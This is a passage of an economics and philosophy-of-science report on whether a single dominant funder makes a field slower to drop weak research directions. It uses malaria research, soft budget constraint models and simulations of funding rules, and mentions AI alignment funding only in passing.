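# Does a dominant funder slow the abandonment of weak research directions? Evidence from science and from AI alignment

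## What it means for one funder to slow the correction of research

Some research fields have a dominant funder, a single foundation, agency or donor that supplies so much of the money that most projects it refuses could find no other payer. In much of medicine and physics, by contrast, several government agencies, charities and companies support the same kind of work, so a team that one of them turns down can apply to another. A researcher, organisation or field that could not continue without one particular funder has single-patron dependence. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, is a recent example of a field with a dominant funder. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has supplied a large share of the field's outside funding.

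A research direction is a body of work that shares a method or hypothesis and competes with other directions for people and money. A direction is weak when its expected value, given the evidence available at the time, is lower than that of other work the same money could fund. A weak direction may still produce papers, and some of them may be correct.

Suppose that a field has one main funder and that a research direction in it stops producing results. For the field to abandon that direction, someone has to notice the problem, say so publicly, and redirect the money. The people best placed to notice probably depend on the funder's grants, and the people who would have to speak up will be applying for more next year. The money moves only when the funder decides to move it. Do weak directions therefore last longer in such a field than they would elsewhere?

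Malaria research in the 2000s shows how complicated the question can be in practice. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008), a New York Times report, put spending on malaria research in the late 1990s at as little as $84 million a year. The Gates Foundation then spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research from 2000 to early 2008, or roughly $150 million a year. One direction the foundation backed was intermittent preventive treatment in infants (IPTi), in which babies receive an antimalarial drug at routine vaccinations whether or not they are ill.

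*When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) reconstructs the history of IPTi from documents and 29 interviews. The first trial, published in 2001, found 59% fewer episodes of clinical malaria. In 2003 researchers formed a consortium with the foundation's money and announced that they would have enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005. Later trials had weaker results, and protection across all of them was 30%. An expert group at the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the treatment in October 2006, with close monitoring. New trials then reported severe adverse reactions, and a year later the group withdrew its recommendation and asked for more data. Meanwhile, the foundation had commissioned an outside review, which favoured further investment. The WHO group endorsed IPTi in April 2009.

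Late in 2007 the WHO's malaria chief, Arata Kochi, complained about the foundation in an internal memorandum that McNeil obtained. He wrote that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" in which each had an interest in protecting the others' work. The foundation's head of global health rejected this, saying the foundation encouraged external review, and a WHO spokeswoman said the memorandum was the view of one department. These accounts leave open whether the foundation was pushing a doubtful direction past its critics or cautious officials were holding up a sound one.

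### Detection, public statement and reallocation

Self-correction happens when people in a field recognize that a research direction is weak, say so publicly, and move staff and money away from it. The traditional idea covers only correcting the scientific record. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, Ioannidis (2012) describes it as the expectation that someone will eventually try to replicate a wrong result and fail, and that the record will then change. He argues that this does not happen by default, because a false finding stands unchallenged if nobody tries to replicate it.

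Detecting weak research takes money for replications, rival methods and reviewers without a stake in the answer, and in a single-patron field the dominant funder controls nearly all of that money. It can leave detection underfunded without wishing to suppress anything, merely by preferring new work to checks on old work. Kochi's complaint about independent review describes a related problem: if every competent reviewer holds a grant from the same source, few independent reviewers are left. In *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about competitive grants in general: communities need diverse background assumptions to stay critical, and funding that makes their members more alike leaves blind spots. But a large funder can also pay for detection. The Gates Foundation's outside review of IPTi, for example,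 came from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, which convened a committee to examine the treatment's usefulness, safety and practicality.

Even where no single funder dominates, scientists often lose confidence in their findings without saying so publicly. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 scientists, many of them psychologists, and 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. The loss of confidence was on the public record in only 17% of the cases they described. Of those who had kept quiet, 68% did not feel sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, 33% worried about hurting coauthors, and 24% worried about how others would see their loss of confidence. Respondents were recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for scientists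 in general.

None of those reasons for keeping quiet involves a funder, so silence in a field with one funder is poor evidence that anyone fears it. But a funder that controls the next grant can add another reason. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of malaria may not be feasible, experts warn* reports that the head of a Gates-supported organisation joked to a group of scientists that it was wise to back the goal of quick eradication "if you want to get funded". A single joke is thin evidence, but it describes how a funder can give people a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

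The funder's power is clearest when money is reallocated. Schweiger and colleagues argue that funding systems should make it easy to abandon fruitless ideas quickly, and warn that scientists and organisations whose careers depend on such ideas go on defending them. When there are many funders, a direction tends to shrink gradually as they lose interest one by one, and its defenders can seek support from those that remain. When one funder dominates, the direction continues at full size if its defenders persuade that funder, and may end within a grant cycle if they don't.

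### Three rival claims

One claim is that a dominant funder is slow to abandon weak research directions. It chose the direction, and its staff have their reputation for good judgement at stake. Its critics depend on it for funding, and it never sees a rival funder withdraw, which would have been a warning. If this claim is right, weak directions in fields with one dominant funder should on average last longer than comparable directions elsewhere.

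The opposite claim is that a dominant funder speeds up the abandonment of research directions, because it can end one with a single decision. Nobody has to coordinate a dozen agencies, and no other agency picks up what the main one has dropped. If this is right, both good and weak directions should be short-lived and end abruptly under a dominant funder.

A dominant funder may also make errors larger, because no other funder offsets them, without changing the average time it takes to abandon a weak direction. On this amplification claim, that time varies more under a dominant funder. One such funder might drop a weak direction in a year, while another might fund its favourite for decades.

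Individual cases, however striking, are not enough to show which of these claims is right. A funder that supported a dead end for thirty years fits both the delay claim and the amplification claim, and one that closed a failing programme overnight fits both the speed claim and the amplification claim. A proper test needs many research directions, including unremarkable ones, and a comparison group with several funders.

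### Late stops and false stops

A funder can stop a weak direction after the evidence has turned against it (a late stop) or stop a direction that would have succeeded (a false stop). The evidence is always noisy, so a good direction can have three bad years and a weak one can have a lucky result. A funder in effect sets a bar for continuing. Raising the bar ends weak directions sooner but also ends more good ones. Only better or earlier evidence reduces both kinds of error at once. Schweiger and colleagues note that a few research projects account for most of the value, so one false stop may lose more value than several late ones.

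The number of funders changes the balance too. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) argues that organisations differ in how they combine individuals' errors. It models a hierarchy, in which a project must pass every level, and a polyarchy, in which any of several units can approve a project alone. To apply this to research, suppose each funder judges the evidence independently and continues a good direction with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.3.

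| Who decides | Good direction stopped | Weak direction continued |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20% | 30% |
| Two funders, either of which can continue it alone | 4% | 51% |
| Two funders, both of which must agree | 36% | 9% |

A field with two independent funders loses far fewer good directions than a field with one, but it keeps weak ones alive more often. This arithmetic makes the speed claim the natural starting point. The delay claim needs some further reason why a dominant funder would see worse evidence than an independent one, or judge its own directions more leniently. In the example, the dominant funder's chance of continuing a weak direction would have to rise from 30% to above 51% before the field with one funder became slower to stop.

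Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat the trade-off between rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones as central, and weigh it against the cost of more thorough evaluation. In their earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), they judged the conditions that favour polyarchies, which spread decisions among several parties, to be more plausible. These models concern which projects to accept, though, and a funder reviewing its own old grants is in a different position from one reading a new proposal.

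### Measuring concentration

In research policy, "funding concentration" has an established meaning, which is that money goes to few recipients. This report is about dependence on a single funder. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 papers on concentration among recipients, and most of that literature favours spreading grants more widely. These findings bear only indirectly on dependence on a single funder, since one funder can support many small teams and many funders can support the same laboratory.

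The usual measure of concentration among funders is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all funders. It is 1 when a single funder provides all the money and approaches 0 when there are very many small funders. In a hypothetical field where one funder provides 70% of the money and three others provide 10% each, the index is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. Here it is about 1.9, so this field with four funders is about as concentrated as one with two equal funders.

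The index also bears directly on the amplification claim. Suppose that each funder independently misjudges a weak direction with probability *p* and, when it does, puts its whole budget there. The expected share of the field's money in the weak direction is then *p*, however concentrated the funding is, but the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by the index. With *p* at 0.2, the standard deviation is 20 percentage points for four equal funders, 29 for the invented field and 40 for a single funder. The chance that more than half of the field's money goes to the weak direction is under 3% with four equal funders. It is 20% in the invented field, where the outcome depends entirely on whether the largest funder misjudges the direction. Sah and Stiglitz find a similar pattern in the choice of managers, in a passage quoted in Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions*, with the number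 of good managers varying less under more decentralised systems.

The calculation depends heavily on the funders being independent. Four funders that use the same reviewers and follow each other's grants behave more like one, so the index will understate the danger. The index can also overstate the danger, for instance when a dominant funder practises regranting, which means giving other people budgets to make grants on their own judgement. An index for a whole field can also hide dependence within it. If four equal funders each support a different direction, the researchers in each direction still depend on a single funder.

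### Why the question is hard to test

People often learn that a research direction was weak only afterwards, and sometimes not even then. In 2008 a blog post, Malaria Matters' *IPTi still in limbo, doubts remain*, described intermittent preventive treatment of malaria in infants (IPTi) as no closer to use after several years of intensive research. The WHO formally recommended it in 2010. Some ten years later, *Evaluation of health system readiness and coverage of intermittent preventive treatment* reported that seven randomised trials supported IPTi, with 30% less malaria illness and 23% fewer hospital admissions, but that only Sierra Leone had adopted it on a large scale. A grant evaluator's post, *IPTi for malaria*, called it underused and placed it among the most promising new programmes in the evaluator's pipeline. A writer in 2008 could have listed IPTi as heading for a late stop, while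 one in 2021 could have called ending it in 2007 a false stop. Strictly, neither outcome settles whether the direction was weak in 2007. That depends on what the evidence then justified and what else the money could have done, so a researcher counting late stops has to reconstruct both.

Comparisons between fields with and without a dominant funder are also subject to selection bias. A field may have a single funder because all the others considered it and left. McNeil notes that drug makers had largely abandoned malaria before the Gates Foundation arrived. If such fields are harder than average, their research directions will fail more often and take longer to fail, and a simple comparison will wrongly attribute this to the funder. The bias can also make the funder look better than it is, if it is good at finding neglected fields where progress is about to become easy.

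Because of missing records, histories of science will overstate how often funders are slow to abandon weak directions. A direction that a funder ended after one disappointing year may leave no papers, no name and nobody with a reason to write its history, while one that ran for thirty years leaves an archive. Ioannidis observes that in most fields, most data, protocols and analyses become unavailable soon after publication or even before it. Funders hold some of what is missing, but Schweiger and colleagues report that access to rejected proposals is often restricted, and that agencies can become defensive when their data might invite criticism of how they work. In a field with a single funder, the organisation whose conduct is in question holds nearly all such files.

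Even a close comparison leaves several explanations open. The Gates Foundation also funded research on seasonal malaria chemoprevention, a monthly course of drugs for children under five during the malaria season, and the same WHO department reviewed it. That review went so smoothly that D'Souza and Parkhurst's interviewees regarded it as a model. The recommendation came six years after the first trial, whereas the expert group endorsed IPTi eight years after its first trial. But the evidence for chemoprevention was also far more consistent (86% protection in the first trial and 75% overall), its researchers never formed an official consortium with a policy goal, and the WHO had reformed its advisory committees between the two reviews. Because the foundation funded research on both treatments, its dominance alone cannot explain why one review went well and the other badly.

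## An economic model of why a single funder keeps paying for failing projects

A dominant funder could be slow to stop funding weak work even if it were well informed, unbiased and unconcerned about embarrassment. The argument comes from the economics of lending. In the late 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai described how state firms in planned economies kept losing money because their managers expected the state to cover the losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. A research project has one when its leaders expect the funder to give it more money even after it has proved poor.

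Most explanations of the problem were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin offered an economic one in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). The lender in their model cares only about profit but still keeps paying for projects it would rather not have started.

### One lender or two

Every project in the model needs one unit of money per period and returns nothing until it is complete. A good project takes one period and returns more than it cost. A poor project takes two periods and returns less than the two units it cost. The entrepreneur knows from the start which kind she has, but the lender finds out only after committing the first unit. The entrepreneur benefits personally if the project is completed, for instance in reputation, and loses if the lender stops it halfway.

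Suppose there is a single lender with plenty of money. By the time it learns that a project is poor, it has already spent the first unit and only has to decide whether to spend the second. The lender can supervise the project, which takes effort but raises the chance of a payoff. Let Π* be the expected return on a completed poor project, minus the cost of supervision, when the lender supervises as much as is worthwhile. Stopping leaves the lender with a loss of 1, and continuing leaves it with Π* − 2. It therefore continues whenever Π* is greater than 1, even though the project loses money overall if Π* is less than 2. The lender would like to announce in advance that it will stop every poor project, because that would deter applicants with poor projects, but nobody would believe the announcement because the lender would do better by continuing once it had spent the first unit.

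Now suppose there are two lenders with one unit each. The original lender has nothing left for the second period, so the other lender has to provide the money. The new lender cannot observe how carefully the original one supervised the project, so it asks for a fixed payment if the project succeeds. This payment reduces what the original lender gains from success, so the original lender supervises less. Let Π** be the resulting lower return. If Π** is less than 1, refinancing would lose money and the project stops. Entrepreneurs with poor projects foresee this and do not apply.

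The two systems choose different projects only when Π* > 1 > Π**. If Π* is below 1, even a single lender stops poor projects, and if Π** is above 1, two lenders refinance them as well.

### A worked example

Suppose a completed poor project pays 3 with probability *a* and nothing otherwise, and the supervision needed to reach probability *a* costs 2*a*². A single lender maximises 3*a* − 2*a*² by choosing *a* = 0.75, where the marginal return of 3 equals the marginal cost of 4*a*. Its expected return after paying for supervision is 2.25 − 1.125 = 1.125. Because this exceeds the second unit of funding, which costs 1, the lender refinances the project. It loses 0.875 overall, compared with 1 if it had stopped.

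With two lenders, the new lender needs to get back 1 on average, so it asks for 1/*a* if the project succeeds. The original lender keeps 3 − 1/*a* and supervises until 3 − 1/*a* = 4*a*. This rearranges to 4*a*² − 3*a* + 1 = 0, which has no real solution because its discriminant, 9 − 16, is negative.

The project stops because the lenders cannot agree on any terms. If the new lender expected *a* to be 0.75, it would ask for 1.33. The original lender would then keep only 1.67 from a success and would supervise only enough to make *a* about 0.42. Expecting that, the new lender would ask for 2.4, which would reduce *a* to 0.15. It would then have to ask for 6.67, which is more than the project can pay.

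To see how this affects the lenders' overall results, suppose 70% of entrepreneurs have good projects and a good project returns 1.5.

| | Single lender | Two lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a completed poor project pays | 0.75 | 0 |
| Expected return after supervision costs | 1.125 | 0 |
| Result of starting a poor project | −0.875 | −1 |
| Do poor entrepreneurs apply? | Yes | No |
| Average result per entrepreneur | 0.09 | 0.35 |

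With the same supervision cost, a single lender refinances whenever the completed project pays more than about 2.83. Two lenders refinance only if it pays at least 4, which is also the payoff at which a poor project starts to cover both of its units. This match comes from the example's cost function. In the general model, two lenders may refinance some projects that lose money overall.

The single lender attracts more poor projects because it supervises them better than two lenders would, which makes them worth completing.

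### Good projects that take a long time

Dewatripont and Maskin also show that dividing the money among small lenders can be harmful. They add a project that takes two periods and pays very well, but lenders cannot tell it from a poor project after one period. Capable entrepreneurs can choose between this project and a quick, modest one. If small lenders assume that every unfinished project is poor, they refinance none of them. Capable entrepreneurs then choose quick projects, which makes the lenders' assumption correct. This can happen even if nearly all entrepreneurs are capable.

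Large lenders make another outcome possible, in which capable entrepreneurs expect a second round of money and choose the slow project. The profits from these projects outweigh the losses on poor ones. Suppose the slow project in the worked example pays 5. If the capable 70% all choose it, large lenders supervise unfinished projects only lightly, because supervision helps only the poor ones. The average result is about 1.60 per entrepreneur, compared with 0.35 when small lenders fund only quick projects.

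In research, the loss from divided funding would be hard to detect, because researchers who expect no second grant may never propose slow projects. When a funder mistakenly ends a promising project, there is at least a record of the decision.

### Disagreement between funders

Dewatripont and Maskin's two-lender case assumes that the original lender runs out of money, or is at least unwilling to put more into the project. Huang and Xu (2002), in *R&D Financing and the Boundary and Ownership Structure of the Firm*, drop this assumption. In their model, each funder could pay for the whole project, but two funders who share it can still fail to agree on how to rescue it.

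Their model is also closer to research because nobody knows at the start whether a project is good. The researcher finds out after one stage of work and the funders after two. A bad project has produced nothing by then, but a third investment can rescue it if the funders choose the right plan. Choosing it requires two pieces of information, and each funder has only one.

In Huang and Xu's example, a drug company and a venture capitalist fund a gene therapy for heart disease. The company knows about demand, and the venture capitalist knows about production costs. They can rescue the project, at a cost of 109, either by narrowing the therapy to fewer heart diseases or by combining it with traditional treatment.

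| Demand, known only to the company | Plan | Company receives | Venture capitalist receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Narrow | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Moderate | Mix | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| High | Narrow | 47 | 65 | 112 |
| High | Mix | 48 | 40 | 88 |

Narrowing the therapy is the better plan in both cases, and only narrowing covers the cost. But when demand is high, the company receives slightly more from mixing, so it has a reason to understate demand. Side payments do not solve the problem. Huang and Xu prove that the company will report honestly only if the probability of narrowing does not rise with the demand it reports, but an efficient choice requires it to rise. The funders could ignore the reports and choose at random, with a 70% chance of narrowing, but they would receive 101 or 104.8 on average and lose money, so they stop the project. A single funder with both pieces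 of information would choose narrowing and continue.

This result holds only when a rescue is barely worthwhile. If the rescue cost 100 instead of 109, even the random choice would earn back the money, and the two funders would have no reason to stop.

The prospect of being stopped also changes what the researcher does. In the model, a researcher who discovers that her project is bad would most like to see it rescued, but would rather quit early than have it ended later. She therefore quits when there are two funders, because they would end the project, and keeps quiet when there is one, because it would rescue the project. The single funder cannot solve this by paying researchers to admit failure, because a payment large enough to persuade someone with a bad project would also persuade people with good projects to report failure and collect it.

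Joint funding also has costs, which Huang and Xu model as a fixed charge per stage. Suppose that completing a bad project wastes 1 unit, that joint funding costs 0.1 per stage, and that a single funder pays 0.05 to gather both pieces of information. Their formula then favours joint funding when more than about 14% of projects are bad. In an earlier version of the argument, *Financing Mechanisms and R&D Investment* (1998), Huang and Xu also concluded that many investors should fund highly uncertain research and that internal funding is better for other research. Guo, Huang and colleagues restate the model and test it on the drug industry in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (2020).

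A funder that knows it will struggle to stop projects can instead be more careful about which ones it starts. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, argue that centralised economies did this through bureaucratic screening, which rejected promising projects, delayed innovation and could reduce the number of projects running in parallel. Screening works better when people already understand the science, which Qian and Xu use to explain why centralised economies did much worse in computing than in nuclear technology or aerospace. A dominant research funder that behaved the same way would make many of its mistakes before any grant began, so a study of how long its grants lasted would miss them.

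### Applying the model to grants

A foundation receives no repayment, so something else must replace the payoff of 3, possibly the hope of a late result. If a foundation values a discovery as a lender values money, it will, like the lender, fund another year whenever the chance of a discovery justifies that year's cost. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the lender makes this choice only once, because a poor project is complete after two periods. But a research direction has no fixed end, so the funder may face the same choice every year and have a reasonable case for continuing each time, while the total cost grows well beyond what the result could be worth.

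The foundation may also care about the researchers. Dewatripont and Maskin note that a lender who counts the entrepreneur's private benefit, as a benevolent planner would, refinances more readily. If the expected return is 0.8 and the entrepreneur gains 0.3 from completing the project, a profit-seeking lender stops but a benevolent one continues. Similarly, a patron that feels responsible for a whole field may be slower to end a grant than one interested only in results.

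The people who make grants have their own interests, which may affect what they fund. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) surveys several models in which bank managers have such interests. In Janet Mitchell's model, outsiders cannot see a bank's accounts but can see when it forces a borrower into liquidation, so a manager may extend bad loans to protect a reputation for competence. A foundation's programme officer may be in a similar position, since closing a grant is often more visible than renewing a disappointing one. Aghion, Bolton and Fries find that punishing failure can make this problem worse, because managers who expect to be dismissed if their bank fails may extend bad loans to hide its losses. However, managers who are safe from dismissal become too tough on borrowers.

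None of these staff problems requires a dominant funder, however, since a programme officer at one of a dozen agencies also has a reputation to protect. A model by Li, also in Maskin and Xu's survey, comes closer to describing dependence on a single patron. Refinancing goes ahead if either the bank or the firm wants it, so a project can continue even when the bank expects to lose money on the second unit. A dominant funder that relies on its own grantees for advice may give them a similar power to keep projects going.

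Dewatripont and Maskin's explanation of why two lenders stop funding a failing project does not apply well to philanthropy. It depends on the original lender having to give part of the return to the new one. Two foundations that value a discovery regardless of who gets the credit do not have to divide its value. In the worked example, the original foundation would still supervise until *a* = 0.75, and the new foundation would pay 1 unit of money for an expected benefit of 2.25. Two such foundations would therefore keep funding the project, just as a single funder would. The argument applies to foundations only to the extent that they compete for credit.

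Huang and Xu's argument applies better to foundations, because they can disagree about how to rescue a project even when they expect no financial return. But it requires funders to hold separate information and to need each other's agreement. Foundations that share their reviews don't meet the first condition, and ordinary grants often don't meet the second, because if one funder withdraws, another can fund the project alone. Adding funders to a field may therefore soften its budget constraint, as in the earlier arithmetic based on Sah and Stiglitz.

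Deterrence is also weaker in research. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that an entrepreneur loses by starting a project that the lender later stops. A researcher whose grant ends after one period has still received a salary and perhaps published papers, so she may apply anyway. If all the poor entrepreneurs in the worked example applied, two lenders would average 0.05 per entrepreneur and a single lender 0.09, so stopping the poor projects would be worse than completing them. In Huang and Xu's model, too, a commitment to stop projects improves efficiency only if it persuades people with bad projects to quit.

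A dominant patron may also be able to make credible threats to stop funding, which the lender in the model cannot. Dewatripont and Maskin consider a single round of lending and assume that the parties can renegotiate any promise. A patron that sees the same applicants every few years has a reason to build a reputation for stopping poor projects. In the example, ending a poor project costs the patron only 0.125 more than completing it, while each poor proposal that its reputation discourages saves it 0.875. A small funder has less reason to build such a reputation, because much of the benefit goes to other funders.

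### A patron with a fixed budget

So far, we have assumed that the single lender always has a spare unit of money and no better use for it. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that their model depends on how much uncommitted money a lender has, whatever its total size. A large lender that has put all its money into slow projects cannot rescue any of them. Similarly, a foundation that has promised its whole budget for the year may have a hard budget constraint even if it dominates its field. The concentration index does not measure how much of a funder's money is uncommitted.

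Whether a funder continues a project also depends on what else it could fund. In a model by Berglöf and Roland that Maskin and Xu discuss, a bank can either refinance an old project or fund a new one. If the new projects are good enough, it stops the old one even though refinancing would be profitable. In the worked example, refinancing returns 1.125 for one unit, while a new project returns 1.5 if it is good and nothing within the period if it is poor. The patron should stop old projects once more than 75% of new ones are good. If only 70% are good, a new project returns 1.05 on average, so continuing is better.

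Continuing poor projects leaves less money for new work. With 10 units a year and 70% of new projects good, the patron would eventually start about 7.7 projects a year and spend the other 2.3 units completing poor projects from the year before. A reputation for continuing can then reinforce itself, because it attracts more poor proposals, which worsen the patron's new options and give it more reason to continue. A reputation for stopping has the opposite effect.

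The number of research groups in a direction may matter too. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Segal in which a monopolist passes up an investment that would make it profitable because it expects a larger subsidy if it stays in trouble. When there are many more firms than the government needs, each firm's chance of a subsidy is too small for it to risk skipping the investment. By analogy, a funder will find it harder to refuse the only group working on a direction than one of ten.

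In this example, a patron is right to continue an old project when 70% of new ones are good, because the money has no better use. The old project is therefore not weak in the sense used here. A patron stops too late only if something else is involved, such as a programme officer's concern for their own reputation. Suppose the officer minds closing a project as much as losing 0.2 units of return. The officer will then wait until new projects return 1.325 on average, which requires about 88% of them to be good. When the share of good new projects is between 75% and 88%, the old project is weak but the officer still renews it.

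## Models of how funding shapes what a research community explores

The lender in the refinancing model always finds out whether a project is poor, but a research funder may not, because nobody learns much about a direction unless someone pays for work on it. In several models of this problem, earlier choices determine what evidence is available for later ones.

### Exploring a landscape of projects

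Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates a field with a single central funder. Each square on a grid represents a possible project, and neighbouring squares represent similar projects. A square's height is the value of the result its project would produce. A 100-by-100 grid has 100 hills and 50 working scientists.

Grants last two to seven years. When a grant ends, the scientist adds the value of her project to the field's total and applies to work on the most valuable neighbouring square. She competes with newcomers who propose projects at random places on the landscape, and about one applicant in five succeeds. Each simulation covers 50 years.

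The landscape changes as scientists work. Repeating a completed project has no value. A major discovery lowers the value of similar projects and creates a new hill elsewhere.

Avin compares five rules for choosing among the applicants.

| Rule | Who receives grants |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | The applicants with the most valuable projects (an unattainable benchmark) |
| Peer review | The applicants with the most valuable projects, among those similar enough to past or present work for reviewers to judge |
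| Lottery | Applicants chosen at random |
| No newcomers | Existing grant holders, always |
| Triage | Half by peer review, and half by lottery among projects that reviewers cannot judge |

In the simulation, the lottery produced much more value than peer review on large landscapes. When the model included all the changes to the landscape, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect foresight. Peer review had high renewal rates and relatively low long-term gains. The simulated reviewers correctly judge every project they can assess, but they can only assess projects near earlier ones, where scientists have already made many of the discoveries. A funder can therefore stay too long in an exhausted area even if it assesses every familiar proposal correctly.

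The result depends on how far from earlier work reviewers can judge projects. Avin assumes a limit of two squares, based partly on a study by Boudreau and colleagues in which proposals scored best when about half of their key terms were new and much worse when more than 70% were. The lottery beats peer review when the limit is two or three squares. If reviewers can judge projects further away, the lottery's advantage may disappear, though triage still beats peer review even at four or five squares. Each comparison averages only five runs.

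A lottery also ends good lines of work as often as exhausted ones. With a success rate of one in five, a scientist has a 4% chance of winning two renewals in a row, so a direction that needs 15 years of work by the same team would rarely survive. In the simulation, ending a good line of work does little harm because all scientists are equally skilled and gain nothing from experience or from equipment they already have. Avin acknowledges that funding experienced researchers may have benefits that the model omits.

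The case for a lottery is stronger when it is used only for proposals that reviewers cannot tell apart. *Alternative Models of Research Funding*, by Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, discusses a reanalysis of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Review scores picked out the top 2% of proposals, but between the top 2% and the top 20% they had almost no relation to later results. The agency's cutoff usually falls within that range, so a lottery there would lose little information.

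All of Avin's simulations have one funder, so they compare rules for allocating money and cannot show whether adding funders would help. Several funders with the same reviewers would probably keep funding the same research directions, while a single funder could fund a wide range of them by giving out some of its money at random.

### Giving up too early and holding on too long

In Avin's simulation, reviewers know the value of familiar projects. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) instead models scientists who have to learn which of two methods works better. In each round, every scientist uses her preferred method 1,000 times, then updates her estimates using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. The better method succeeds 50% of the time and the worse one 49.9%, so if someone tried each method for one round, the worse one would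 look better about 48% of the time.

The scientists never test a method they think is worse. If early results make the better method look bad, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. They return to it only if the method they are using starts to look even worse. But if they overrate a method, they keep using it and so keep collecting evidence about it. In this model, abandoning the better method by mistake is therefore harder to correct than staying too long with the worse one.

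Communication can make false stops more likely. Groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two colleagues settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. When everyone has the same information, one misleading result can persuade the whole group to switch. But limiting communication also slows learning, and Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found a robust trade-off between how reliable a community is and how quickly it reaches a conclusion.

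Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach. He used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few investigated it seriously again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria do cause ulcers. Zollman suggests that the field might have done better if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more had been too stubborn to believe it.

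He represents stubbornness as a strong initial belief, which works like a stock of imaginary earlier results. For example, suppose a funder expects a direction to succeed in 60% of trials and will drop it if that estimate falls below 50%. The table shows the results for a good direction that has an unlucky start, with 8 successes in 20 trials, and for a weak direction that succeeds in only 40% of trials.

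| Strength of the initial belief | Estimate for the good direction after its unlucky start | Trials before the funder drops the weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trials | 47% (dropped) | About 10 |
| 100 trials | 57% (kept) | About 100 |
| 1,000 trials | 60% (kept) | About 1,000 |

At 20 trials a year, the most stubborn funder would take 50 years to drop the weak direction. The funder in the middle row also keeps the good direction, but it spends five years on the weak one. A funder cannot know in advance whether a direction is good or weak, so the stubbornness that keeps it from dropping good directions also makes it slow to drop weak ones.

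Zollman therefore argues that communities need temporary diversity. When he combined very strong initial beliefs with limited communication, groups often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. The benefit of diversity also depends on the problem. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) challenges the generality of the result about communication. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman accepts that diversity has little value when the better option is easy to identify. He adds that many of the field's large-scale predictions remain untested, although some laboratory experiments have found that groups search better with less information.

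A dominant funder that reads all its grantees' reports is much like a group whose members all see each other's results. If it always backs the direction that looks best, one misleading result could end work on a good direction across the whole field, even if the grantees never speak to each other.

But a dominant funder can also avoid this more easily than individual scientists can. A scientist who tests the less promising method bears the downside herself, while everyone benefits from what she learns. A funder responsible for the whole field gets both the downside and the benefit, so it has a reason to keep some people working on its second choice, and it doesn't need stubborn researchers to do so. *Let's not agree to disagree* (2019) similarly argues that there are ways to maintain diversity with smaller downsides than stubbornness.

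*If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) makes a related argument about drug companies. Suppose approach A has a 60% chance of being viable and approach B has a 50% chance, and an experiment on a viable approach succeeds half the time. Two experiments on A have a 45% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 47.5% for one experiment on each approach. A single company with two experiments should therefore try both. Two companies with one experiment each would both choose A, even if they had to share the reward when both succeeded.

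Arora and colleagues tested this on 49,866 early-stage drug projects from 1996 to 2023. Where the average company ran more projects, companies collectively worked on a wider range of drug targets. Greater variety was associated with a higher chance that at least one project would reach clinical trials, although each project was less likely to succeed. However, companies with only one project were more likely to try new targets. The data are observational, and the model covers which projects to start, so neither shows that large organisations are better at stopping weak projects.

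### How a sponsor can change a field without corrupting anyone

A funder may also affect which methods researchers use to judge success. Holman and Bruner (2017) illustrate this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Bernard Lown's group at Harvard tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether irregular heartbeats became less frequent, which took days or weeks.

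Drug companies funded researchers who used the faster method. One of them, Morganroth, already held his views before he worked with the companies. When Winkle found possible deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The funded researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. According to one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

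Holman and Bruner adapt Zollman's model to show how this happens. Twenty researchers compare a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Some researchers use methods that make the drug look better than it is. A sponsor pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favours the drug by more than a set margin. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of one of the others. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to copy her.

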